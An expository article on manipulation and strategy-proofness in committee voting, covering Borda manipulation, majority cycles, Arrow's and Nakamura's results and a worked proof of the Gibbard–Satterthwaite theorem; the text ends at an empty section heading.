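# Strategy-proof and manipulation-resistant voting in committees

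## Committees, ballots and voting rules

A committee choosing one of several alternatives often asks each member to rank them and then applies a fixed rule to the rankings. A rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever gain by reporting a false ranking. Under most familiar rules, members can sometimes gain this way, and very few rules are strategy-proof when there are three or more alternatives.

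A committee of three chooses among a, b, c and d by the Borda rule. A member's first choice earns 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none, and the highest total wins. Two members rank the alternatives b, a, c, d, and the third ranks them a, b, c, d. If all three report honestly, b gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points and a gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so b wins. The third member can make a win by reporting a, c, d, b instead. That ballot still gives a 3 points but gives b none, so a wins by 7 to 6, even though the third member still prefers b to c and d.

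Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, uses the term strategic voting for securing a preferred outcome by misrepresenting a preference. Macmillan's *Manipulability and the Borda Count*, a textbook section, extends small examples to larger electorates by adding voters whose ballots cancel out. Each pair of new members with exactly opposite rankings of the four alternatives adds 3 points to every alternative, so the same false ballot works in a committee of five, seven or twenty-one.

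Successful manipulation depends on what the third member knows about the other ballots. Suppose the other two members had ranked the alternatives c, b, a, d and b, c, a, d. Honest voting would elect b with 7 points to c's 6. The false ballot a, c, d, b would instead elect c, the third member's second-worst alternative, with 7 points against 5 each for a and b.

In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) tested how information about other voters affects manipulation under the Borda rule. They put 144 people, nearly all students, into committees of three at the University of Bonn, with four alternatives and a cash payment that depended on the winner. One member of each committee learned the other two members' preferences. Honest voting would elect that member's second choice, and a well-chosen false ballot would elect the first choice, for a gain of 1.50 euros.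 When informed members knew the others' preferences but not their ballots, 11% manipulated in this way under one set of payoffs and 17% under another. When they also saw the ballots, about half of those who could manipulate did so. Nearly half of the informed members who had not seen the ballots instead moved their second choice to the top, apparently to make sure that nothing worse won.

Kube and Puppe treat the figure of one half as an upper bound for committees outside the laboratory. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from students who played for small sums, in groups that the experimenters reshuffled after each vote. The French Academy of Sciences, of which Borda was a member, tried his rule and abandoned it, partly because the voters had learned to manipulate it.

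The members of these committees want different things, whereas the members of a jury share a goal and differ only in what they know or how well they judge. In a jury, some members can help everyone by ignoring their own judgment when they vote. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives the example of three people who must decide by simple majority which of two equally likely states of the world is true. Two of them judge correctly two times out of three, and the third is never wrong. If everyone votes as they judge, the majority is right with probability 8/9. If one of the weaker members always votes for one state and the other always votes for its opposite, their votes cancel, the infallible member decides alone, and the committee is always right. The paper also shows that voting weights matched to each member's competence make it rational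 for all to vote as they judge. This remedy is not available to the Borda committee above, because its third member understands the situation and simply prefers a.

In the literature, "committee" can also mean the group that voters elect. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues study elections in which each voter approves some candidates and the votes select a fixed number of winners. They ask whether, when a large enough group of voters agrees on a candidate, at least one voter in the group approves of a winner. In what follows, the committee is the group that votes, and it chooses a single alternative.

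### Rankings, profiles and rules

A committee has n members who choose among m alternatives. Each member has a strict ranking, an order from best to worst without ties. There are m! possible rankings, or 24 for four alternatives. A profile lists every member's ranking, so with three members and four alternatives there are 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 possible profiles.

A deterministic rule assigns one winner to every profile. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2017) give the number of such rules for n members and m alternatives as m raised to the power (m!)ⁿ. With three members and three alternatives, that is 3 to the power 216, which has 104 digits. Most of these rules are absurd, and there are too many to examine one by one, so theorists write down properties that a sensible rule should have and ask which rules have them.

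A voting rule may also use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studies decision schemes, which assign each alternative a probability at each profile, with the probabilities summing to 1. One decision scheme draws a ballot at random and picks its top alternative. On the honest ballots of the opening example, b would win with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3. A deterministic rule is a decision scheme that gives one alternative probability 1 at each profile, though which alternative that is can vary between profiles.

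Five properties come up constantly:

- A rule is anonymous if members can swap ballots without changing the result. The Borda rule is anonymous. A plurality vote among shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million shares is not: as Kurz and colleagues point out, the largest holder's favourite wins whenever the other two disagree.
- A rule is neutral if it treats the alternatives alike, so that renaming them renames the winner and changes nothing else. A rule that keeps the existing policy unless everyone agrees on a replacement is not neutral.
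- A rule is monotonic if moving an alternative up on some ballots, with the order of the rest unchanged, never lowers its chance of winning. If the third member of the Borda committee lifts b from second place to first, b's lead grows from 8–7 to 9–6.
- A rule is unanimous if an alternative that everyone ranks first wins for certain. The rule "always choose a" fails, since it picks a even when all the members put b on top.
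- A rule is Pareto efficient if an alternative has no chance of winning whenever all the members prefer some other one to it. All three members of the opening committee rank c above d, so d must have probability zero.

Pareto efficiency implies unanimity, because if an alternative is at the top of every ballot, every member prefers it to each of the others. Unanimity does not imply Pareto efficiency. A scheme that follows the members when they agree on a first choice, and otherwise picks one of the four alternatives at random, is unanimous but would sometimes pick d even when every member prefers another alternative to it.

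Even mild requirements such as anonymity and neutrality can conflict. Suppose two members rank a and b in opposite orders. Exchanging their ballots produces the same profile as exchanging the names of the alternatives. Under an anonymous rule, exchanging the ballots leaves the result unchanged, while under a neutral rule, exchanging the names also exchanges the alternatives' chances of winning. A rule with both properties must therefore give a and b equal chances, which no deterministic rule can do. A committee that wants a definite winner can break the tie by alphabetical order, which gives up some neutrality, or by the chair's casting vote, which gives up some anonymity.

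### The committee as a simple game

Anonymity is the usual condition that no member counts for more than another. In many committees some members do count for more, and game theorists describe their power with a simple game, which consists of a set N of voters and a list W of winning coalitions, the groups with the power to decide. They normally assume that a winning coalition still wins if someone joins it. A winning coalition is minimal if it would lose if any one member left, and the minimal winning coalitions are enough to reconstruct W.

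Three small committees cover most of the cases that matter. The last column of the table gives the quota, followed by the weights of members 1, 2 and 3. A coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota.

| Committee | Minimal winning coalitions | Veto players | Quota and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-person majority | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | none | [2; 1, 1, 1] |
| Unanimity | {1,2,3} | 1, 2 and 3 | [3; 1, 1, 1] |
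| Chair with a veto | {1,2}, {1,3} | 1, the chair | [3; 2, 1, 1] |

A veto player belongs to every winning coalition. The chair in the last row needs one of two colleagues to win, and the colleagues cannot win without the chair. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are also veto players. Kurz and colleagues represent the Council's yes-or-no votes with a quota of 39, a weight of 7 for each permanent member and a weight of 1 for each of the other ten members. If one permanent member stays out, the remaining weights total 38, one short of the quota.

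*The topology of simple games* (2025) defines a passer as a player whose presence makes any coalition win, and describes a player who is both a veto player and a passer as a dictator. The chair can stop a decision but cannot force one alone, so the chair is a veto player but not a dictator.

A simple game is proper if a coalition and the remaining members can never both be winning. All three committees in the table are proper. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) observes that without this condition, a coalition and its opponents could take turns overturning the status quo. Both sides can still lose in a proper game. This never happens in the majority committee, where one side of any split wins. In the chair's committee, however, neither side can decide if the two colleagues both oppose the chair, and the list of winning coalitions does not specify what should happen then.

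### Rules that represent a committee

In *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees*, d'Aspremont and Peleg (1988) connect simple games, which describe who has power, to voting rules, which turn ballots into decisions. Under a given decision scheme, a coalition is winning for alternative x if x has probability 1 whenever all the coalition's members rank x first, however they rank the other alternatives and whatever the other voters report. A coalition is winning under the scheme if it is winning for every alternative. The scheme represents a committee if the two have exactly the same winning coalitions.

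A coalition is winning under a scheme if the scheme chooses its members' common first choice with probability 1 in every profile where they have one. It is losing if this fails in at least one such profile. The winning coalitions always form a proper game, because if two disjoint coalitions were both winning, one could rank a first and the other b, and the scheme would have to choose both alternatives with probability 1.

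Plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most first places wins, represents the three-person majority committee because any two members who agree on a favourite can elect it. Under the Borda rule with four alternatives, two members who agree can still lose. In the opening example, two of the three members rank b first, but a wins after the third member's false report. Only all three members together can be sure of electing their common first choice, so by this definition the Borda rule represents the unanimity committee.

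That looks odd, because two of the three members can guarantee a victory for b under the Borda rule if they coordinate. If one reports b, a, c, d and the other b, d, c, a, then b has 6 points and each of the other alternatives has 2, and the third member can lift none of them above 5. But both members really rank the alternatives b, a, c, d, so at least one of them has to misreport. Peleg's book *Game Theoretic Analysis of Voting in Committees* (1984) distinguishes three notions of what a coalition can bring about and calls a procedure "tight" if they coincide. The Borda rule here is not tight, because a pair has more power through coordinated ballots than through honest ones.

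One rule for the chair's committee, adapted from a test in d'Aspremont and Peleg's construction, selects either the chair's first or second choice. The first choice wins if at least one colleague prefers it to the second, and the second wins if both colleagues prefer it to the first. With three or more alternatives, this rule represents the committee. The chair and one colleague who share a favourite always get it, the chair acting alone may not get their favourite, and the two colleagues cannot get an alternative that the chair ranks third.

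The colleagues have no reason to lie under this rule, since each only votes between two alternatives, but the chair does. Suppose the chair's ranking is a, b, c and both colleagues rank the alternatives b, a, c. If the chair reports honestly, the colleagues choose between a and b, and b wins. If the chair reports a, c, b instead, they choose between a and c, and a wins. As in the Borda committee, the false ballot works by ranking the strongest rival lower.

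d'Aspremont and Peleg note that every proper committee in which all the members together can win has a representation that is Pareto efficient, neutral and monotonic, for any number of alternatives. The representation can also respect the committee's symmetries, so that members with the same power, such as the chair's two colleagues, are interchangeable in the rule. Finding a representation becomes difficult only when the rule must also give the members a reason to be honest.

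Requiring a representation is essential because a dictatorship can otherwise provide both efficiency and honest voting. If the rule always picks member 1's favourite, member 1 has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot has any effect, so no one can gain by voting dishonestly. This rule is also neutral, monotonic, unanimous and Pareto efficient. D'Aspremont and Peleg regard the problem of finding an efficient rule with honest voting, without further requirements, as mathematically trivial and of no practical interest. Requiring a representation rules out the dictatorship for all three committees in the table because member 1 cannot win alone in any of them.

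Anonymity would also exclude the dictator, but it would exclude every rule that gives the chair a veto as well. A representation lets a committee have exactly the inequality its founders intended. It also suits the way committees work over time. D'Aspremont and Peleg point out that a committee usually decides several issues during its existence, with two alternatives on one occasion and five on another. The voting procedure may change with the number of alternatives, but the distribution of power should stay the same.

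In *Game-theoretic analysis of voting in committees*, Peleg (2002) looks for voting procedures that are immune to deviations by coalitions as well as by individual voters. Such procedures exist for any number of alternatives if the committee has a veto player, but otherwise only up to a certain number, which Peleg calls the committee's capacity. The three-person majority committee has no veto player. If its members have three different favourites, no winning coalition agrees on a first choice, and majority preferences may form a cycle.

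## Majority cycles in a committee

Suppose the members of the three-person majority committee rank three alternatives as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | c | a | b |
| 3 | b | c | a |

Members 1 and 2 prefer a to b, members 1 and 3 prefer b to c, and members 2 and 3 prefer c to a. The committee therefore prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each time by two votes to one, although no member has a circular preference. This is a majority cycle. The possibility of such cycles is called Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

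A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other. In this example there is none. The three members can have different favourites without producing a cycle. For example, a would beat both b and c if member 3 instead ranked the alternatives b, a, c.

In a cycle, the order of voting can decide the result. If the committee first votes between a and b and then puts the winner against c, c wins. If it starts with b and c, a wins, and if it starts with c and a, b wins. Whoever sets the agenda can make any of the three options win by holding it back until the last vote.

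### How often cycles occur

Theorists often estimate the frequency of cycles by assuming impartial culture, which means that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the other voters. With three voters and three alternatives, all 216 combinations of rankings are then equally likely.

A member with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". A cycle in this direction needs at least two votes for each preference, or six in total, so each of the three members must hold exactly two preferences and lack a different one. Only the three rankings in the table fit, and the members can hold them in 6 arrangements. The opposite cycle adds another 6, so 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

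For three alternatives and a very large electorate, Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the probability of a Condorcet winner as

3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.912,

so a cycle occurs about 8.8% of the time. If a's contests against b and c were independent, a would win both with probability 1/4, and the three alternatives together would have a 3/4 chance of producing a Condorcet winner. But a voter who ranks a first supports it in both contests, and a voter who ranks it last opposes it in both. This gives the two contests a correlation of 1/3, and the arcsine term adds its effect.

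With four alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to about 82.5%. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that as the number of alternatives grows, this probability keeps falling and approaches zero.

Ties can also prevent a Condorcet winner. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, find that with three alternatives the exact probability of a Condorcet winner is close to the limit for odd numbers of voters but much lower for even numbers. In the extreme case of a two-member committee, an alternative needs both votes to win a contest, so there is a Condorcet winner only if both members rank the same alternative first, which happens in a third of profiles.

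Small committees often face long lists of alternatives. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, gives the example of friends choosing a holiday rental from a website. For three voters and a large number m of alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture is about 2.78/√m. With 10,000 rentals, the probability is less than 3%.

Sauermann points out that friends do not rank rentals at random. Someone who likes the beach will rank many beach houses highly, and some rentals are simply better than others. The Mallows model, which Caizergues and colleagues also analyse, allows for such agreement. It starts from a reference ranking and makes each other ranking less likely the more swaps of neighbouring alternatives it takes to get there from the reference. If each swap halves the probability, the chance of a cycle with three members and three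 alternatives falls from 5.6% to 3.1%. Cycles disappear if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives lie on a line and each member likes them less the further they are from that member's favourite in either direction.

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman prove in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that impartial culture is the worst case for three alternatives, but only if the distribution from which the voters' rankings are drawn does not itself have a cyclic majority, a condition that Sauermann spells out. The condition fails if each member has one of the three rankings in the table above, each with probability 1/3. A committee of three then has a cycle with probability 6/27, or 22%, four times the figure under impartial culture. Sauermann proves that no other distribution gives a higher probability. Under the same distribution, a cycle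 becomes almost certain as the electorate grows.

The 8.8% figure also depends on voters being equally likely to prefer either alternative in every pair. If they are even slightly more likely to prefer a to b, a will almost certainly win that contest in a large enough electorate. When every pair is unbalanced in this way, the probability of a cycle approaches either 0 or 1 as the electorate grows. Impartial culture is therefore a poor way to predict how often a real committee will meet a cycle, but the theorems below require only that a cycle be possible.

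### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. When there are three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters greater than one, no rule for turning the members' rankings into a group ranking satisfies all the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Meaning | Pairwise majority voting, odd number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts every profile. | Satisfies it |
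| Collective rationality | The result is a consistent ranking: if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. | Fails it |
| Pareto condition | If every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. | Satisfies it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. | Satisfies it |
| No dictator | No voter's preferences always prevail. | Satisfies it |

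Majority voting fails collective rationality because majority preferences can form a cycle. A committee could keep majority voting and avoid cycles by accepting only preference profiles that don't produce them, but it would then give up unrestricted domain. A dictatorship satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

Ranking the alternatives by their Borda points always gives a consistent order, apart from ties, but it violates independence. In the earlier Borda example, the third member put a ahead of b in points by moving b from second place to last. This changed the group's order of a and b even though no voter's order of the two changed. The false ballot worked only because of this violation.

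### The core and the Nakamura number

A committee that needs only one winner does not need a complete group ranking. It may only need to find an alternative that no winning coalition would replace. In d'Aspremont and Peleg's definition, x dominates y if every member of some winning coalition prefers x to y. The core is the set of alternatives that no other alternative dominates.

In the three-person majority committee, the core is empty at the cyclic profile, since a dominates b, b dominates c and c dominates a. With the same rankings, the unanimity committee's core contains all three alternatives. No two alternatives are in the same order on all three ballots, so none dominates another. If member 1 is a chair with a veto, a still dominates b and b still dominates c, but c no longer dominates a because the chair prefers a. The core then contains only a, although a does not dominate c, since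 the other two members prefer c.

A committee's Nakamura number is the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions with no member in common, or infinity if no such collection exists. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that the core is nonempty at every profile if and only if the number of alternatives is less than this number. Kumabe and Mihara, in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011), describe the result as a limit on how many alternatives a committee can deal with rationally.

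In the majority committee, any two winning coalitions overlap, but {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} have no member common to all three. Its Nakamura number is therefore 3, and its core is guaranteed to be nonempty only when there are two alternatives. The unanimity committee has only one winning coalition, {1,2,3}, so its Nakamura number is infinite. The chair's committee also has an infinite Nakamura number, because the chair belongs to every winning coalition. A veto player's favourite is in the core however many alternatives there are, since no winning coalition can form against it.

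To see how the theorem works, suppose {1,2} prefer a to b, {1,3} prefer b to c and {2,3} prefer c to a. Each member belongs to only two of these coalitions, so each needs to hold only two of the three preferences, which fit into a consistent ranking. Member 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c, member 2 ranks them c, a, b and member 3 ranks them b, c, a, which is the cyclic profile again. The same construction works for any collection of winning coalitions with no common member, using a cycle with as many alternatives as coalitions. Every member can rank any extra alternatives at the bottom.

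Conversely, suppose the core is empty. Every alternative is then dominated by another, so moving repeatedly from an alternative to one that dominates it must eventually lead back to an earlier one. If there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number, the winning coalitions that produce this cycle must have a member in common. That member's preferences would be cyclic, which is impossible.

In a committee without a veto player, the Nakamura number is at most the number of members (Kumabe and Mihara, *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, 2011). This is because each member is left out of some winning coalition, and these coalitions have no member in common. A committee of seven without a veto player therefore cannot be sure of a nonempty core with seven alternatives.

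Requiring a larger majority can raise the number up to this limit. If a committee of five needs four votes to decide, each winning coalition leaves out at most one member. It takes five such coalitions for every member to be left out of at least one, so the Nakamura number is 5 and the core is never empty with up to four alternatives. The drawback is that the committee may fail to decide. When the members split three to two between two alternatives, neither side wins and both stay in the core.

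This trade-off remains when voting weights are unequal. In a proper committee where one side of every split wins and nobody has a veto, a minimal winning coalition loses if any member leaves. That member and everyone outside the coalition must therefore form a winning coalition too. The two winning coalitions share only that member, and because nobody has a veto, some third winning coalition excludes the member. The Nakamura number is therefore 3, so the core can be empty with three or more alternatives.

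### Why a cycle gives someone a reason to lie

A rule that represents the majority committee must choose an alternative whenever two members rank it first. At the cyclic profile, each member has a different favourite, so this requirement does not determine the winner. Suppose the members know one another's preferences and the rule picks c. Member 1, who ranks c last, can report b, a, c instead of a, b, c. Members 1 and 3 then both report b as their first choice, so the rule must pick b, which is member 1's second choice. Member 2 ranks b last but cannot prevent this alone.

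Choosing another winner only gives a different member a reason to lie. If a wins, member 3 can report c, b, a and elect c with member 2's support. If b wins, member 2 can report a, c, b and elect a with member 1's support. This argument applies to every deterministic rule that represents the majority committee with three alternatives, whereas the earlier Borda example depended on how that rule awards points.

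In the chair's committee, the rule could pick a, the only alternative in the core. Member 3 ranks a last and would like to join member 2 in electing c, but the two are not a winning coalition. A nonempty core does not guarantee honest voting. Under the rule described earlier for this committee, the chair could still gain by ranking the strongest rival lower than the chair truly does.

Choosing at random does not always remove the temptation to lie in the majority committee. d'Aspremont and Peleg set each member's utility at 0 for the last choice, 1 for the second and 1 + δ for the first, where δ is positive. The probabilities of the three alternatives add up to 1, so at least one alternative has probability 1/3 or more. Suppose it is c. If member 1 votes honestly, the chance of getting a or b is at most 2/3, so the expected utility is at most (2/3)(1 + δ). Reporting b, a, c makes b certain,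 for a utility of 1. Member 1 therefore gains by lying whenever δ is less than 1/2, which means that b is worth more than two-thirds as much to member 1 as a. If a or b has the high probability instead, the same calculation applies to member 3 or member 2, respectively.

Adding up the three members' utilities gives a stronger result. At the cyclic profile, each alternative is one member's first choice, another's second and the third member's last, so their expected utilities from honest voting add up to 2 + δ under any lottery. Each member could get a utility of 1 for certain by lying as above. If δ is less than 1, the total is less than 3, so at least one member expects less than 1 and gains by lying. A lottery that gives each alternative a probability of 1/3 prevents such gains only if members value their first choice at least twice as much as their second.

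A strategy-proof rule must make honest voting a member's best choice under every utility function that fits their ranking, including those with a small δ. With three alternatives, no representation of the majority committee is strategy-proof, whether or not it uses chance.

d'Aspremont and Peleg show that the same problem arises in some committees with one large member. Suppose member 1 has 3 votes, four other members have 1 vote each, and a decision needs 4 votes. Member 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c, member 2 ranks them b, c, a, and members 3, 4 and 5 rank them c, a, b. If c is likely to win, member 1 can join member 2 in ranking b first. If a is likely to win, member 2 can join the other three small members behind c. If b is likely to win, any one of members 3, 4 and 5 can join member 1 behind a. Each of these coalitions has exactly 4 votes.

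All these lies depend on knowing the other members' preferences. In the three-person committee, if member 2 ranked a first, member 1's honest ballot would elect a, and the false ballot b, a, c would elect b instead. Even with a little uncertainty, lying still gives member 1 a better result on average if member 1 values b nearly as much as a and is confident enough that the others' rankings complete the cycle.

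## Strategy-proofness and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Under a strategy-proof rule, a member does not need to guess how the others will vote, because an honest ballot is at least as good as any other, whatever the rest of the committee reports. Formally, let f be a deterministic rule, Pᵢ the true ranking of voter i, and P₋ᵢ the rankings that the other voters report. The rule is strategy-proof if, for every voter i, every Pᵢ, every P₋ᵢ and every false ranking Pᵢ′,

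f(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) = f(Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ), or Pᵢ ranks f(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) above f(Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ).

With three members and three alternatives, there are 216 profiles, and each member has five false rankings at each profile, for a total of 3,240 possible misreports. The rule is manipulable if even one of these helps the member who submits it.

The philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected in 1961 that no voting procedure could pass this test. According to Salles's *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, they stated the conjecture in passing, in the first pages of a paper mainly about another problem. Gibbard proved it in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same result in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, Satterthwaite could not publish the result as it stood in the thesis because a journal had already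 accepted Gibbard's article. *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (Satterthwaite, 1974) tied it to Arrow's theorem instead, and the journal version followed in 1975.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if voters may report any strict ranking and at least three alternatives can win, a deterministic voting rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie, as explained earlier, so the hard part is to show that no other rule is strategy-proof.

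### The proof for two voters and three alternatives

Suppose two members choose among a, b and c by a strategy-proof rule under which each alternative can win. The proof first shows that if a wins, and a member changes their ballot without moving any alternative from below a to above it, then a still wins. This property is a form of monotonicity.

To see why, suppose the change made b win. The original ballot must rank a above b, since otherwise a member who truly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. The change did not move b above a, so the new ballot also ranks a above b. But then a member whose true ranking is the new ballot would gain by submitting the original one. Strategy-proofness rules out both gains, so b cannot win. Reny (2001) gives this argument for any number of voters and alternatives in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*.

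This property is stronger than ordinary monotonicity, which applies only when the order of the other alternatives stays fixed. The Borda rule satisfies ordinary monotonicity but not the stronger property. In the opening example, a wins when the third member reports a, c, d, b. If that member reports a, b, c, d instead, b wins, even though no alternative has moved above a.

Strong monotonicity has two consequences:

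- If both members rank a first, a wins. Some profile elects a, because every alternative can win. Lifting a to the top of both ballots and then rearranging b and c below it leaves a the winner.
- If both members rank a above b, b loses. Otherwise b would still win after both members lifted a to the top of their ballots, although both would then rank a first.

The same holds for any other alternatives in place of a and b.

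Now suppose member 1 ranks a first and member 2 ranks b first. If member 1 ranks b above c, then both members do, and c loses. Likewise, c loses if member 2 ranks a above c. So c could win only if member 1 reports a, c, b and member 2 reports b, c, a. The table shows what would follow if c won in that case.

| | Member 2 reports b, c, a | Member 2 reports b, a, c |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 reports a, c, b | c (assumed) | a |
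| Member 1 reports a, b, c | b | both a and b |

In the top right cell, c cannot win because both members rank a above it. If b won there, member 2 could move from the top left cell to the top right one and get b instead of c. So a must win. By the same reasoning for member 1, b must win in the bottom left cell. Strong monotonicity then requires two different winners in the bottom right cell. The move down from the top right cell keeps a first on member 1's ballot, so a must still win. The move right from the bottom left cell keeps b first on member 2's ballot, so b must still win. Since a and b cannot both win, c never wins when the two first choices are a and b, and the winner is always one of the members' first choices.

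The order of the lower alternatives does not matter either, so the result depends only on the two members' first choices. Suppose a wins at some profile where member 1 ranks a first and member 2 ranks b first. By strong monotonicity, a still wins if member 1 swaps b and c. If member 2 could make b win by swapping a and c, member 2 would gain by misreporting, and the rule would not be strategy-proof.

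We still have to show that the same member always prevails. Let (a, b) be the case where member 1 ranks a first and member 2 ranks b first, and suppose a wins in that case.

- At (c, b), c must win. If b won, a member 1 with the ranking c, a, b could report a first and get a instead of b.
- At (c, a), c must win again. If a won, a member 2 with the ranking b, a, c could change (c, b) into (c, a) by reporting a first, and get a instead of c.

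Each step replaces one member's first choice with the alternative that neither member ranks first, and member 1's first choice still wins. Repeating the two steps from (c, a) leads to (b, a), (b, c) and (a, c), which are the remaining cases in which the first choices differ. When both members have the same first choice, it wins. Member 1 is therefore a dictator. If b had won at (a, b), the same argument would have made member 2 the dictator.

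### More alternatives and more voters

Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, uses similar steps for two voters and any larger number of alternatives. Sen assumes that the rule is unanimous. The proof works even if voters cannot report every ranking, as long as for every two alternatives x and y, some permitted ballot has x first and y second. With ten alternatives, 90 suitable rankings out of 3,628,800 would be enough. Single-peaked preferences fail this condition because if b lies between a and c on the line, nobody ranks a first and c second.

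Sen extends the result to three voters by treating members 1 and 2 as a single voter who submits two identical ballots. The resulting two-voter rule is also strategy-proof, because changing the pair's ballots one at a time cannot improve the result under their shared ranking at either step, so changing both cannot improve it. The two-voter theorem therefore implies that this rule has a dictator, either member 3 or the pair.

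Suppose a strategy-proof rule makes member 3 the dictator whenever members 1 and 2 submit identical ballots. Let a be member 3's first choice, and suppose b wins at some profile where members 1 and 2 disagree. Member 1 could make a win by copying member 2's ballot, so member 1 must rank b at least as high as a. Now suppose member 2's true ranking is the same as member 1's. If both vote honestly, a wins, but member 2 could make b win by submitting their ballot from the original profile, so the shared ranking must put a at least as high as b. Since rankings are strict, a and b must be the same alternative, which makes member 3 a dictator at every profile.

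If the pair is the dictator, fixing member 3's ballot leaves a strategy-proof rule for members 1 and 2, and one of them must be its dictator. That dictator is the same whichever ballot member 3 submits. Suppose instead that member 1 dictates when member 3 submits one ballot, and member 2 dictates when member 3 submits another. Suppose also that the first ballot ranks a above b, member 1 ranks b first, and member 2 ranks a first. If the first ballot is honest, b wins, but member 3 prefers a and can make it win by submitting the second ballot, so the rule is not strategy-proof. The same method extends the result from three voters to four, and so on.

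### Two alternatives

The theorem requires that at least three alternatives can win. With only two, a member can lie only by supporting the one they like less, so a voting rule is strategy-proof exactly when gaining a supporter never turns a winning alternative into a losing one.

Every such rule has a fixed family of winning coalitions for a. Alternative a wins if the members who prefer it form one of these coalitions, and otherwise b wins. Adding a member to a winning coalition produces another winning coalition. If both alternatives can win, the family contains the whole committee but not the empty coalition. The chair's committee fits this description if a is a new policy and b is the existing one.

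If the rule is also anonymous, only the number of supporters matters, so *a* wins if it gets at least *q* votes, for some quota *q*. A committee of five has five such rules, with quotas from 1 to 5. When *a* needs *q* votes to win, *b* needs 6 − *q*. A neutral rule must treat *a* and *b* alike, so *q* must equal 6 − *q*, which gives *q* = 3, a simple majority.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for two alternatives that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. This related theorem also allows for indifferent voters and tied results. Positive responsiveness means that if alternative a is winning or tied and a voter changes their mind in its favour, a wins outright. A committee may still have good reasons to want a different quota. Many require a supermajority to amend a constitution, for example, which gives up neutrality but keeps the rule strategy-proof.

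Indifference can complicate even a choice between two alternatives. Basile, Rao and Rao (2024), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, describe a rule that always picks a or b but also asks members about c. The rule picks b if the first of two members prefers b to a, or if that member is indifferent between them and prefers c to both. Otherwise it picks a. Neither member can gain by lying, because the first either gets the alternative they prefer or does not mind which wins, and the second has no influence. Yet the choice between a and b can depend on how the first member ranks c, which cannot win. With more alternatives, one voter's indifference can also let other voters affect the outcome. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, characterise the strategy-proof rules by combining voting by committees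 with sequential dictatorship, in which the next voter chooses among the alternatives that the first likes equally.

A committee facing three options could eliminate one and vote on the other two. This is strategy-proof as long as the members' votes don't affect which option is eliminated. If members vote on which one to eliminate, any of the three can win, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the procedure as a whole.

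### Rules that pick several winners

Some rules can return a set of tied alternatives instead of a single winner. Whether a voter can manipulate such a rule depends on how voters compare sets. For example, an optimistic voter judges a set by its best alternative, and a pessimistic voter judges it by its worst.

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz published a theorem about these rules in 2000. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each can be the sole winner at some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, there must be a voter whose first choice is always among the winners. If the rule is also anonymous, the winners always include every voter's first choice. One such rule returns every alternative that at least one member ranks first. It gives nobody a reason to lie, but at the cyclic profile it returns a, b and c, which doesn't help the committee decide.

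A weaker requirement, named after Jerry Kelly, allows more useful rules. Under it, a lie succeeds only if every alternative in the new set is at least as good for the voter as every alternative in the old one. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) proves that several rules based on majority voting meet this requirement. One is the top cycle, which selects the smallest set of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that alternative.

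At the cyclic profile, the top cycle contains all three alternatives. If member 1, whose true ranking is a, b, c, reports b, a, c, then b becomes the only winner. A pessimistic member 1 would prefer this outcome because it rules out c. It is not a gain by Kelly's criterion, however, because the original set also contained a, which member 1 prefers to b. The requirement therefore allows the same misreport that undermined deterministic rules for the majority committee.

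A committee that needs one policy must still choose from the set. If it breaks ties alphabetically, the rule is deterministic and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. If it draws lots, the theorem no longer applies, because it covers only deterministic rules.

### Grades, points and other ballots

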